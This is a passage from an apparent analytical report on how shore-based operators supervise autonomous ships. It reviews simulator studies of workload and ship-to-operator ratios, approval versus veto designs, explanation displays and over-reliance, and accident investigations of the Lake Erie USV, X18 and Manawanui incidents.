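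*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the ESREL safety conference, also compared supervising one ship with supervising three. In two simulator exercises with gamers and navigators, workload was higher with three ships. Display design affected how well navigators understood the situation, and some designs were particularly hard for novices. A ratio of ships to supervisors tested on one set of screens may therefore not hold on another.

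MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, tested supervision of up to six ships. In *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) divided 13 men aged 21 to 72 into groups supervising one, three or six cargo ships. Most were current or former mariners, nautical students or port traffic controllers. Each did four half-hour sessions, three of which included an incident: another vessel breaking the collision regulations, a vessel suddenly appearing on the chart, or a rudder failure. Participants had to notice the problems themselves, without audible alarms or pop-up messages.

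| Average result | One ship | Three ships | Six ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated situational awareness (lower is better) | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Self-rated workload (lower is better) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Reaction time, in seconds | 37 | 25 | 52 |

Awareness and workload worsened almost entirely between one ship and three. Only the differences between one ship and six were statistically significant, but Arholm concluded that the system did not support adequate awareness of more than one ship. Because the two ratings had a correlation of 0.94, they are better treated as a single finding.

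Reaction times and passing distances did not differ significantly, but this is weak reassurance. Reaction times varied so much within groups of about four people that the test could reliably detect only a difference of roughly a minute or more between the averages. A delay of that length would use up more than half of the margin in the head-on example. In the incident with the slowest reactions, the single-ship group passed the other vessel at an average of about 200 metres and the six-ship group at about 40 metres. With so few people, that difference could be chance, but it would be rash to treat the groups as equally safe.

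Arholm also found that participants who felt more aware thought they had performed better, but they did not keep significantly further from the other vessel. A company can therefore learn about workload by asking its operators whether they can cope with another ship, but their answers are a poor guide to safety.

The European project MUNIN planned for one operator to supervise six ships, actively monitoring each for five minutes and then passively watching all of them for half an hour. If each ship needs five minutes of attention an hour, the fan-out formula allows 12 ships, so MUNIN used half of the theoretical maximum. But according to Arholm, the project's report does not explain how the project chose six or tested that number, and it describes the results as inconclusive. Rødseth and Wennersberg's one-minute takeover estimate therefore also depends on a ratio that nobody has shown to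 work.

Newer evidence on supervising more vehicles per person comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored three to nine simulated cars in a suburb modelled on Coventry. They only had to spot cars that might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator. Situational awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants could handle nine for a short time without a significant drop in performance.

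This result makes MUNIN's six ships look more plausible for monitoring alone. It does not support six ships for someone who also has to intervene, because the experiment assigned that job to another person. If one supervisor and one intervening operator share six ships, the centre still needs one person for every three ships, the same as if two operators each handled three alone. Separating the jobs may still be safer, because the supervisor can keep watching the other ships while the operator deals with a problem.

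The simulator studies are more reliable about the direction of the effect of adding ships than about its size. Three separate research groups, using different screens and participants, found that supervising three ships was harder than supervising one, or that people did it worse. It would be surprising if all three were wrong. But none of them compared two ships with three, and none can show that supervising three is safe enough.

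Serious failures should be rare, so a small sample can't measure how often they happen. Even if all 32 participants in Veitch and colleagues' experiment had intervened successfully, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 9 percent. People in a simulator also expect something to happen, particularly after they have already intervened once, while an operator at four in the morning, after three months without an incident, probably doesn't.

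### Too little to do

An operator can have too few ships to supervise. In the Coventry experiment, people with only three cars tended to micromanage, often misjudging which cars needed manual intervention and handing over control unnecessarily. The equivalent at sea is an operator who cancels a turn that the software was right to make.

Longer periods of quiet make problems harder to notice. The half-hour limit on watching for rare signals goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In an experiment published in 1950, he had people watch a clock and report each time it skipped a second. Arholm also cites a small maritime study from 2018, in which Pazouki and colleagues gave 12 people an automation failure that set off no alarm. All but one of those without specific training missed it.

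Veitch and colleagues' finding that 30 minutes of monitoring did little harm is consistent with this, because Mackworth's participants began to struggle at about half an hour. The finding does not justify a four-hour watch. Arholm also cites a theory by Young and Stanton that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of them. Young and Stanton consider this harder to detect than overload, and a supervisor would probably see only a calm operator watching screens that show nothing unusual.

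Supervising ferries on short routes is boring but leaves very little time to react. The ferries in Man and Persson's study repeatedly make crossings of ten to 30 minutes along the same narrow corridor. Participants worried that operators' minds would wander and that their skills would fade as they intervened less often.

Adding ships does little to keep an operator alert if each ship rarely needs help. If a ship needs help once in every 500 hours, an operator with seven ships gets a call about every 71 hours, or once in nine eight-hour shifts, which is far too rare to keep anybody alert. The ships in the fan-out example, which need attention one-seventh of the time, would keep the operator busy, but an owner would hardly consider them autonomous. As the software improves, the number of ships one person can supervise is likely to be limited by how well the operator can stay ready rather than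 by how much work the operator can do.

MUNIN's five-minute rounds are a better remedy because they give the operator something to do on each ship, but they are too infrequent to serve as a lookout. Suppose the software misses a tanker that becomes visible 12 minutes before a collision. If the operator checks each ship for five minutes once an hour, there is only a 28 percent chance that any part of a check falls within those 12 minutes. Otherwise, the operator would have to spot the tanker while passively watching six ships.

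An operator who does check each ship in turn can also mistakenly apply information about one ship to the next. The experts and experienced mariners in Man and Persson's study consistently named this "carryover effect" as a risk. An operator who has just watched Marit pass a yacht to port may turn to Therese, sailing the other way, and look for danger on the wrong side. The operator can make the same mistake with battery levels, routes, or alarms already dismissed on another ship.

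Sister ships are probably the easiest to confuse, since their screens look alike. The fan-out formula also works best for them, and owners would most like to assign them to the same supervisor. Giving each ship a distinct colour, or having the supervisor say its name, position and course aloud at every switch, might reduce the confusion, though the spoken check would take a few seconds.

### Ratios in use

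The clearest published ratio is Massterly's three ships per operator, but that operator does the chief engineer's job, not the navigator's. An engineer can probably supervise more ships than a navigator can. Kongsberg Maritime points out that much of the chief engineer's work already consists of monitoring automatic systems. A failing pump also usually leaves more time to respond than a tanker crossing the ship's path. Each of the three ships also had its own bridge team to keep the lookout. Kenneth Vestly, the technician on the first three-ship shift, told Workboat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work", and an operator supervising three uncrewed ships would have no crew to talk to.

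The best indication for navigation is one company's plan, described to Man and Persson, to have two navigators and one engineer supervise four to six ships. That comes to two or three ships per navigator. Two is a reasonable place to start. Three is at the level where the simulator studies found a loss of performance, though a colleague at the next desk may make up for some of it.

Companies that run uncrewed survey vessels are less specific. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, writes that the industry is beginning to move from one operator per vessel to one operator for several, and warns against overloading operators with data. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) describes a centre built for coordinated operations with several vehicles, where certified master mariners work as USV pilots. Neither these two sources nor Haagensen gives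 a number of vessels per person.

Even a published number would mean little without its conditions. "Six ships per operator" could mean six survey boats following lines in an empty sea, with two colleagues nearby, or six cargo ships approaching harbours at night. The MASS Code already suggests that a flag state may need to review its approval when a centre adds a ship, so the flag state could approve different ratios for different conditions, perhaps three ships per operator in open water and good visibility, two in moderate traffic, and one in a harbour approach. The centre would then have to show that it has enough people on duty when fog moves every ship into a stricter category.

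## Checking the machine's decisions

A centre with enough operators can give each of them time to intervene, but they still have to recognise which of the software's manoeuvres need stopping. Operators must stop some manoeuvres to add any safety, but if they stop all of them, they are steering the ship from shore.

### Needed and needless interventions

When the software announces a manoeuvre, there are four possible outcomes.

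| | The manoeuvre is dangerous | The manoeuvre is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator intervenes** | Needed intervention made | Needless intervention made |
| **The operator does not intervene** | Needed intervention missed | Needless intervention avoided |

A missed intervention reduces safety, because the ship makes a turn that a person could have prevented. An intervention that is right but too late also counts as missed. A needless intervention mainly reduces the benefit of autonomy. The operator spends several minutes on a ship that did not need help while other ships wait for attention, and the detour may be longer than the one the software had planned. A needless intervention also reduces safety if the operator's manoeuvre is worse than the software's.

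Two rates describe how well an operator does. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous manoeuvres that the operator stops in time, and specificity is the share of safe ones that the operator leaves alone. It is easy to get a perfect score on either rate alone. An operator who intervenes every time has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero.

### Eight encounters in a Norwegian fjord

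Norwegian researchers measured both rates in a ship simulator. Seven deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through the same eight encounters, based on real traffic around a ferry crossing. An alert called the officer to the bridge, where a chart showed the original route and the planned detour. The ship started the manoeuvre one to two minutes after the alert unless the officer took over. The researchers had written the manoeuvres in advance and made some dangerous or clumsy. Three experts independently judged which ones needed intervention.

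Four of the eight manoeuvres were bad. One officer intervened in seven encounters, stopping all four bad manoeuvres but also three good ones. Another intervened only twice and so missed at least two bad ones. Both officers had the same chart and the same amount of time.

The officers did well in simple crossings, where they could work out from the planned track what the software had detected and which rule it was following. They did worse in complicated traffic. In one encounter, a ferry gave way to a cruise ship although the rules required the ferry to hold its course. Five of the seven officers stopped a manoeuvre that the experts considered safe, and two of those five then brought their own ship dangerously close to another vessel without noticing, according to interviews afterwards.

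The officers also rated how well they understood the software's reasoning, but these ratings were not clearly related to how often they were right. A company therefore can't test its supervisors by asking whether they understand what the system is doing. Some of the needless interventions were probably due to impatience, since several officers said they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. A button that starts the planned turn immediately might have prevented those.

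These results are rough because they come from seven people and eight encounters. A larger problem in applying them at sea is that half of the manoeuvres were bad, far more than any owner should accept. If only ten in every 1,000 were bad, an operator with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity would stop eight of the ten, but would also stop 198 of the 990 good ones. If 5 percent of those needless interventions led to a close encounter, the operator would cause about ten close encounters while stopping eight bad manoeuvres.

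Specificity therefore matters more as the software improves. An operator who stopped only one good manoeuvre in 100 would make about ten needless interventions instead of 198. A flag state that tests operators should look at the two rates separately, because a combined score can mislead. With ten bad manoeuvres in 1,000, an operator who never intervened would be right 99 percent of the time.

### Too much trust and too little

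The officer who intervened seven times may have distrusted the software, and the one who intervened twice may have relied on it too much. Distrust leads to needless interventions, and over-reliance leads to missed ones. How much an officer should trust the software depends on the situation, since software that is excellent in open water may be poor among fishing boats.

People can rely too heavily on a system even when they consciously trust it only a little. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2026) describes bridge-simulator exercises with compromised navigation systems. About 83 percent of the cadets and 67 percent of the experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the systems, yet many of them kept relying on the systems in the first simulations. This was partly because instructors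 had prepared the equipment, and trainees rarely question what an instructor has set up. Operators at a remote operations centre may be just as unlikely to question a system that their employer has installed and a flag state has certified.

Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, explain that the more reliable a system is, the more likely its operator is to stop monitoring it actively, which makes it harder to notice when an intervention is needed. A few false alarms or odd turns, on the other hand, can lead an operator to distrust the software and take over early. An operator who always does this never finds out that the software would have handled the situation.

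Mariners are aware of both risks. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or watch officers. Respondents judged two traffic situations from still images and then saw an AI assistant's advice. They were neither hostile to the assistant nor strongly convinced by it. Their written comments included worries about faulty sensors, jammed satellite positioning, and junior officers who would never learn to judge traffic for themselves, and one respondent wrote that the watch officer "would stop thinking by himself".

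Most respondents disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. Its advice was always correct and they had mostly reached the same conclusion already, so they had no reason to change their minds, and their disagreement doesn't show that they distrusted it. A survey can detect over-reliance only if the assistant is sometimes wrong.

### Approving a turn or vetoing it

A human in the loop has to approve each turn the ship makes, while a human on the loop can only veto it. In the crossing tanker example, this difference changes how much time the operator has.

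In a hypothetical case, the software shows the operator a planned turn to starboard ten minutes before a collision would occur. The turn is due to start at eight minutes, and the last safe moment to turn is at three. If the ship needs approval, the operator has seven minutes to give it. If the operator has a veto, they have two minutes to use it before the ship starts turning, and after that they have to undo a turn already under way.

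If the operator is busy with another ship and doesn't answer, a correct turn goes ahead under the veto arrangement but not under the approval arrangement.

If the turn is wrong, perhaps because the software has missed a fishing boat to starboard, the veto arrangement sends the ship towards the boat. The approval arrangement avoids that but leaves the ship on course for the tanker. It helps only if the operator uses the few minutes gained to find a better solution.

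Suppose that in 10,000 such encounters the software is wrong 1 percent of the time and the operator, independently, fails to answer 5 percent of the time. If the ship needs the operator's approval to turn, it keeps heading for the tanker in all 500 unanswered encounters. If it turns unless the operator vetoes the turn, it makes 495 good turns and five bad ones in those 500. The veto's real advantage is probably smaller, because fog and heavy traffic make both software errors and busy operators more likely, but the two failures would have to coincide very often to reverse the result.

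The result reverses when doing nothing is safe. A ship waiting at a quay, or one whose software proposes a shortcut through a narrow channel, loses only time if nobody answers. Requiring the operator's approval makes sense in these cases, and the MASS Code already calls for it for voyage plans. For avoiding collisions, a mixture is probably best. The software would request approval early, turn the ship at once if the operator approves, and otherwise turn it at a deadline unless someone has objected.

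Operators also need a third choice besides accepting the turn and taking over the whole ship. An operator who agrees that the ship must avoid the tanker but would rather slow down than turn should be able to pick that manoeuvre from a list. Taking manual control to make a small correction takes time and leaves the operator with every other task the software was doing.

### What the screen can show

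The simplest aid is the planned track, drawn on the chart next to the original route. It shows what the ship will do and, in an encounter with one other vessel, usually why. For example, a turn to starboard that passes behind a tanker is almost certainly meant to avoid the tanker. With five vessels nearby, the same track could have several explanations.

The next addition should be predicted risk. Zhang and colleagues describe displays that colour each vessel by how close it will come and how soon, in five steps from no hazard to extreme danger. An operator can then see at a glance whether the planned turn removes one danger but creates another. However, the colours depend on limits somebody has chosen, because the collision regulations do not define a safe distance in metres.

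Showing the rule that the software is applying can reveal that it has misread the situation. For example, a ship approaching from behind and to starboard may be overtaking, in which case it has to keep clear. If the screen shows the rule for crossing ships, the operator knows that the software is about to give way to a ship that should keep clear. Zhang and colleagues also found designs that add a score for how well a manoeuvre complies with the rule.

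A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the software is right. Manoeuvres marked "90 percent" should be right about nine times in ten, and an owner can check this only against many past encounters.

All of these displays can look fine when the software has missed the fishing boat, because it calculates the track, the risk colours, the rule and the confidence without the boat. The most useful display for catching this mistake may be the simplest one, which puts a mark on the radar and camera pictures for every vessel the software has detected. The operator can then spot a boat that has no mark, but only if they look and the camera is pointing the right way.

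### Why not the other manoeuvre?

A navigator who disagrees with a turn usually has another manoeuvre in mind. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the software chose its manoeuvre over that one. Jose, Madsen and colleagues built a system that produces such explanations and showed it to four experienced mariners (*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, 2026).

Their collision avoidance software predicts the result of each possible change of course and speed and gives it a cost, which is the sum of several parts such as collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and departure from the planned course or speed. It chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the system takes an alternative and looks for the part of the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage:

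reason shown = the part with the largest (cost of alternative − cost of chosen manoeuvre)

It then translates that part into something a navigator uses, such as the closest distance to the other vessel or the number of a rule. With invented costs, the tanker encounter might look like this:

| Part of the cost | Turn to starboard | Keep course | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 40 | 9 |
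| Breaking the rules | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Leaving the planned course or speed | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **7** | **50** | **12** |

The software turns the ship to starboard. The turn's largest advantage over both alternatives is a lower collision risk, so the screen would show how much farther from the tanker the ship will pass. It would not show that slowing down keeps the ship closer to its plan, because the method considers only the criteria on which the chosen manoeuvre does better. The explanation therefore always favours the software's choice. Adding the strongest point in favour of the alternative would let the operator weigh the two, but there would be more to read.

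The four mariners all held, or had held, senior deck officer certificates. Each watched four recorded encounters on a screen and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in an encounter with two oncoming vessels, where the mariners wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the rules. Explaining the software's costs could not have resolved these refusals, because the software had no means of communicating with other ships.

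The mariners found the explanations useful for understanding the software, especially when they could compare two manoeuvres. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One mariner paid little attention to the explanations in a simple encounter because the track was clear enough, while another expected them to save time when several ships were nearby. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative manoeuvre themselves.

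Four people are enough to find common problems with a design. If a flaw bothers half of all navigators, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of four will run into it. For a flaw that bothers one in ten, the chance is only 34 percent. A sample of four is much less useful for estimating how popular a design is. Even if all four had liked it, the share of all navigators who like it could be slightly under half.

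The study also can't show whether explanations lead to better interventions. All the participants had explanations, so there was no comparison group, and they could pause and rewind. The researchers did not score their decisions. The simulated vessel was an eight-metre boat whose software was given the exact position of every other vessel, so it could not miss one, which is the mistake that matters most. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may be due to novelty.

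### Whether explanations improve interventions

To settle the question, researchers would need to run an experiment in which some of the manoeuvres are wrong and only some of the operators get explanations, and count all four outcomes. The larger maritime studies come close to doing this.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of a collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The display had four levels of detail, covering the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. More detail improved situational awareness without adding to mental workload. But when the display included the reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand what the ship was going to do, and the researchers advise caution where time is short. The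 navigators had to interpret the system but not stop it, so their better awareness is encouraging but doesn't show that they would have intervened at the right moments.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a simulator study with nautical students and licensed navigators. The participants preferred displays that helped them foresee what would happen next, but extra information did not improve every part of their situational awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions. This is worrying because people may come to think that a display meant to help them check the machine's decisions makes checking unnecessary.

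Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and concluded that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, found the same pattern in 25 studies of self-driving vehicles. These results don't count against explanations, because higher trust is an improvement only when the software is reliable, and an explanation that makes an operator trust a bad turn less is useful.

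In experiments outside shipping, people often followed wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI model's two best answers to hard questions adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

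*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which some people saw the evidence an AI assistant had gathered but not its verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the assistant's verdict was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Forms of help that led people to over-rely on the assistant produced no overall gain. A remote operations centre could try something similar by showing the operator the relevant vessels on radar and camera for a few seconds before the planned turn appears, so that the operator can assess the traffic and compare that assessment with the software's. This delay seems acceptable when two minutes are available, but not when there are only 20 seconds.

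None of these participants were navigators at work, and people may be more careful when overseeing a ship than when answering a quiz. Still, the maritime evidence gives no reason to expect the opposite pattern. For now, the safest assumption is that explanations help operators avoid overriding good manoeuvres, which is very useful when most manoeuvres are good, but that operators need an independent view of the traffic to catch the bad ones.

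### The operator who approves everything

The approval rate hardly distinguishes an operator who checks the machine's decisions from one who only delays them. If ten of 1,000 manoeuvres are bad, an operator who catches eight of them and never stops a good one approves 99.2 percent, while an operator who clicks "approve" without looking approves 100 percent.

Checking the machine's decisions matters for accountability because an accountable person has to be able to explain what the ship did. If an operator approves a turn without checking it, an investigator can identify the operator and a court might punish them, but the only explanation available is that the software proposed the turn. Saghafian and colleagues consider it essential that an overseer knows enough to understand what the system is doing and has the power to change it. An approval button provides only that power, yet the operator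 can still take the blame for not understanding the system.

Better records can show which kind of operator a centre has. The most useful record is how long the operator takes to answer each proposal, compared with the difficulty of the encounter. Three seconds may be enough for a lone tanker that the operator has been following for ten minutes, but an operator who also takes three seconds with six vessels in fog is not checking the machine's decisions. The log should also record which camera and radar views the operator opened before answering, and a short reason for each refusal. These details matter even more under a veto arrangement, because silence can mean that the operator agreed, was busy or had left the room.

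The centre then has to compare the answers with what happened. Zhang and colleagues call for audit trails that link each explanation to the operator's response and the outcome. Experts could also replay the traffic for a sample of encounters and judge whether each manoeuvre was safe, as the Norwegian researchers did. The centre could then estimate the operator's two rates from real work. Bad manoeuvres should be rare, so this would take months of data, far more than the 30 days that the MASS Code suggests keeping.

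Tests can produce an answer sooner. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check, and record who notices. A remote operations centre can mix bad proposals into simulator sessions built from recorded traffic, since it can't order a real ship to make a dangerous turn. An operator who approves all ten bad proposals in a test clearly has a problem, but one who stops eight is harder to judge because the true rate at which they stop bad proposals could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The centre would need to repeat the test or pool the results of several operators.

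The same records make managers accountable. If the logs show months of three-second approvals and the company does nothing, it can't credibly blame the operator on duty when one of those approvals leads to a collision.

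## What accident investigations show about remote watchkeeping

Accident investigations show how people behaved on an ordinary working day, with the screens, alarms and procedures their employers had given them, whereas operators in a simulator know it is a test.

Few accident investigations cover remotely supervised civil vessels. Two recent ones concern collisions between a small uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crewed boat, on Lake Erie in 2024 and in a British wind farm in 2025. The New Zealand naval ship Manawanui, lost in 2024, had a full crew, but its loss is a useful third case because people on the bridge misread what the autopilot was doing.

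| | Lake Erie USV | X18, British wind farm | Manawanui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was someone assigned to watch? | Yes, a pilot at home | Not yet published | Yes, a bridge team |
| Could they perceive the danger? | No, the cameras were off | Not yet published | They knew the ship wasn't turning, but not why |
| Was there time to act? | Probably, for a pilot who was looking | Not yet published | Probably, since the check takes seconds |
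| Did they have the means? | Partly: remote control, but no horn | Not yet published | Yes, by switching off the autopilot |
| Could investigators reconstruct it? | Largely, but without video from the USV | Investigation complete, wreck not recovered | Yes, everyone on board survived |

### Lake Erie, 10 August 2024

At about 19:12, a 45-foot motor yacht travelling at some 20 knots ran over a USV that was holding its position about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. Larger recreational boats regularly pass through the area. The USV was a surfboard-shaped SP-48, less than five metres long, built by SeaTrac Systems. A laboratory of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, was using it to collect water samples. The impact threw the man at the yacht's helm to the deck, causing minor injuries, and jammed the USV in one of the propellers.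 The yacht stayed afloat, with about $100,000 of damage. The USV, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in October 2026. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026), a pilot had been monitoring the USV from his home, but the USV's navigation cameras and video recording were off. He therefore could not see the yacht approaching.

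Schuler explains in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (2026) that the USV was in a mode called "adapted hold". Whenever it drifted more than 150 feet, it returned to its preset waypoints by itself while the pilot watched passively. But the software could not assess or avoid nearby traffic, so it could hardly warn the pilot about it either.

The pilot was on the loop for keeping position, but nobody was responsible for avoiding collisions. This mistake is easy to make with a partly autonomous vessel. The pilot has almost nothing to do while the USV holds position, so that feels like the safest time to look away, but the USV could no more avoid traffic by itself than it could under manual control. Rødseth and colleagues' response deadline was effectively zero for an approaching yacht, so the pilot could never safely leave the controls.

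A pilot who was watching would probably have had time to move the USV out of the way. At 20 knots, the yacht covered a nautical mile in three minutes. If a camera could have picked it out at that distance, the pilot would have needed to move the USV only about 20 metres sideways, which takes about 20 seconds at two knots, provided the yacht held its course. But switching on the cameras would not have been enough, because a pilot who glanced at the picture once every ten minutes would have had a 30 percent chance of looking during those three minutes. An automatic traffic alarm would have helped more, because people are bad at keeping a continuous watch over a stationary boat.

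The yacht's operator never saw the USV. He had six decades of boating experience and had taken several safety courses. His boat had no working AIS, the radio system on which larger vessels broadcast their identity and position. Swanson reports in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (2026) that the radar mast was folded down and that he wasn't monitoring the radio or a chart plotter. None of this broke the equipment rules for a boat of that size.

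Radar would probably not have helped much, because a fibreglass hull returns a weak echo. The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have revealed the USV's position and movements, while Schuler reports that the systems typically used on recreational boats in the area were unlikely to detect it. Both can be true if few of those boats carry an AIS receiver. In that case, NOAA could have met a reasonable technical standard even though the USV was invisible to most of the traffic around it.

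He had little more chance of seeing the USV by eye. About one foot of it showed above the water, in three-foot waves, and it had no horn or other sound signal. Even if he could have picked it out at 100 metres, at 20 knots he would have had less than ten seconds to recognise it and turn. The board concluded that he had only a limited chance of spotting it, and that its "visual, electronic, and auditory perceptibility were inadequate" for an area that recreational boats frequent. It also found the pilot's passive monitoring insufficient, which left the USV without a proper lookout.

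Both vessels had a duty to keep a lookout, but the duty was greater on the USV's side. The man on the yacht had no reason to expect a surfboard-sized object in the middle of the lake, while NOAA knew its boat was there and hard to see. The less visible a vessel is, the more its safety depends on its own lookout, so a low hull and switched-off cameras are a particularly bad combination.

The board made six recommendations, which Swanson lists by addressee:

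- The Coast Guard should set nationwide safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including their visibility and how they avoid collisions.
- The Coast Guard should write those standards into federal regulations.
- NOAA should require its uncrewed vessels to be sufficiently visible to other boaters where they operate.
- NOAA should test whether other boaters can in fact detect them.
- NOAA should require remote monitoring that suits each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location.
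- SeaTrac should redesign the SP-48 to make it more visible, as far as practicable.

Only the fifth recommendation deals directly with the person ashore. It is also the most useful for other owners, because it ties the amount of monitoring to what the software can do in its current mode. If NOAA had applied it on Lake Erie, "adapted hold" among pleasure boats would have required more monitoring than a transit across empty water with working collision avoidance. But like the phrase "ample time" in the MASS Code, the recommendation gives no numbers. NOAA still has to decide how often a pilot should look, at which pictures, and what should set off an alarm.

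The board can't compel anyone to act, and the Coast Guard has been slow. It had a draft circular on best practices for uncrewed vessels from September 2020 and a draft internal instruction from July 2021, but had published neither when the board's report appeared. Two days after the collision, NOAA (2024) recorded that the Coast Guard was asking for details of the USV's operations, lighting and collision avoidance system. The Coast Guard evidently did not already have these details, although the USV was a government vessel already working among pleasure boats.

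A stricter reading of the existing rules would cause the industry more trouble than a new standard would. Swanson also mentions a study by a Coast Guard officer who argues that uncrewed vessels break the rules on keeping a proper watch. That is hard to dispute in the Lake Erie case, because the American inland rules, like the international ones, require a lookout by sight and hearing, and the pilot had no picture from the boat. The argument is much weaker for a USV with good cameras, microphones and an attentive operator.

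### The X18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm

Much less is public about the second collision. At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the USV X18 and a crew transfer vessel, Iceni Legend, collided inside the Greater Gabbard wind farm, about 25 nautical miles off Felixstowe on England's east coast. Iceni Legend, 22.4 metres long with six people on board, was taking personnel to a wind turbine. X18, a 4.58-metre fibreglass boat owned by the survey company XOCEAN, was carrying out an underwater survey. The collision damaged Iceni Legend's port bow and let in water, but the vessel returned to port without assistance. X18 was hit on its starboard side and sank. Nobody was hurt.

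These facts come from the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), published in September by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). It gives no causes. MAIB had by then completed the investigation and was preparing a draft, which still had to go to the parties involved for 30 days of comment. The interim report doesn't identify who was supervising X18, from where, or how many other vessels that person was watching. It lists subjects the investigators considered, including the conditions on the day, whether the vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the regulation of uncrewed vessels, but a subject's inclusion doesn't mean the investigators found a fault there.

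The weather was good, with clear skies, a half-metre swell and a ten-knot wind. The interim report also records "sun low in the sky", although at that latitude and hour in mid-September the sun is nearly 40 degrees above the horizon. Sunlight can still glitter on the water at that height, but the crew would not have been looking into a setting sun.

*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, a confidential report to CHIRP, describes a very similar accident. CHIRP is a British programme that lets seafarers report incidents without being named publicly. The crewed vessel was reportedly steaming into the sun's bright reflection near a wind farm, and its crew did not see the low USV, which sank immediately. This may well be the same accident, but the report names no vessels and is not an official finding. Glare may explain why the crew did not see the USV,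 but that would not tell us what the USV's operator saw on a screen.

X18's wreck is still on the seabed, so any recording stored only on board is unavailable. This matters more for an uncrewed boat than for a crewed one, because no survivor can describe what happened on it. The MASS Code requires a remote operations centre to keep its own records, which would solve much of this problem, but X18 is far too small for the code to cover.

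### The autopilot on the Manawanui

The Manawanui was a survey and diving support ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy. On 5 October 2024 it ran onto a reef off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, while surveying the seabed, and sank the next day. All 75 people on board got off.

The navy's court of inquiry released its first findings that November. The ship was heading towards land and the crew tried to turn it, but the autopilot was still on and held it on its heading. The crew concluded that the controls of its thrusters, the swivelling propellers that both drove and steered it, had failed. Nobody checked that the ship was under manual control, which is part of the standard response to a thruster failure. In its final report, in April 2025, the court looked beyond the actions of the people on the bridge and identified shortcomings in training, experience and planning.

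Engineers call this mode confusion, which means that a person believes a system is in one state when it is in another. Unlike the Lake Erie pilot, the bridge team could see the land, feel the ship's motion and tell that it wasn't turning. But they misunderstood why, so they looked for a fault in equipment that was doing what it had been set to do.

A remote operator would have more ways to misdiagnose a problem. If a ship doesn't respond to an order from shore, the thrusters may have failed, the autopilot may be on, the data link may have dropped the order, or the operator's picture may be a few seconds old. The people in Christensen and colleagues' harbour trial who couldn't tell whether the software was steering had a mild form of this problem.

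A status light helps only someone who looks at it, and people under pressure tend to look for evidence of the fault they already suspect. It would be safer if moving the manual controls always took command from the autopilot, as pressing the brake pedal does with a car's cruise control. However, an accidental knock could then switch the autopilot off. A loud signal at every change of mode would reduce the danger of the operator not noticing that the autopilot had switched on or off. When an order has no effect, the screen could also show which system has control, so that the operator doesn't have to search for it.

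The case also shows that having the "means to intervene" is not enough to prevent an accident. The Manawanui had a qualified team on the bridge and a working way to switch the autopilot off, and an inspector would have found both in order, but the team did not know that the autopilot needed switching off.

### Lookout failures with people on board

These problems do not make remote watchkeeping worse than watchkeeping on board, which can also fail. The master of the Solong had a clear radar echo from an anchored tanker for more than half an hour, but his ship still hit it.

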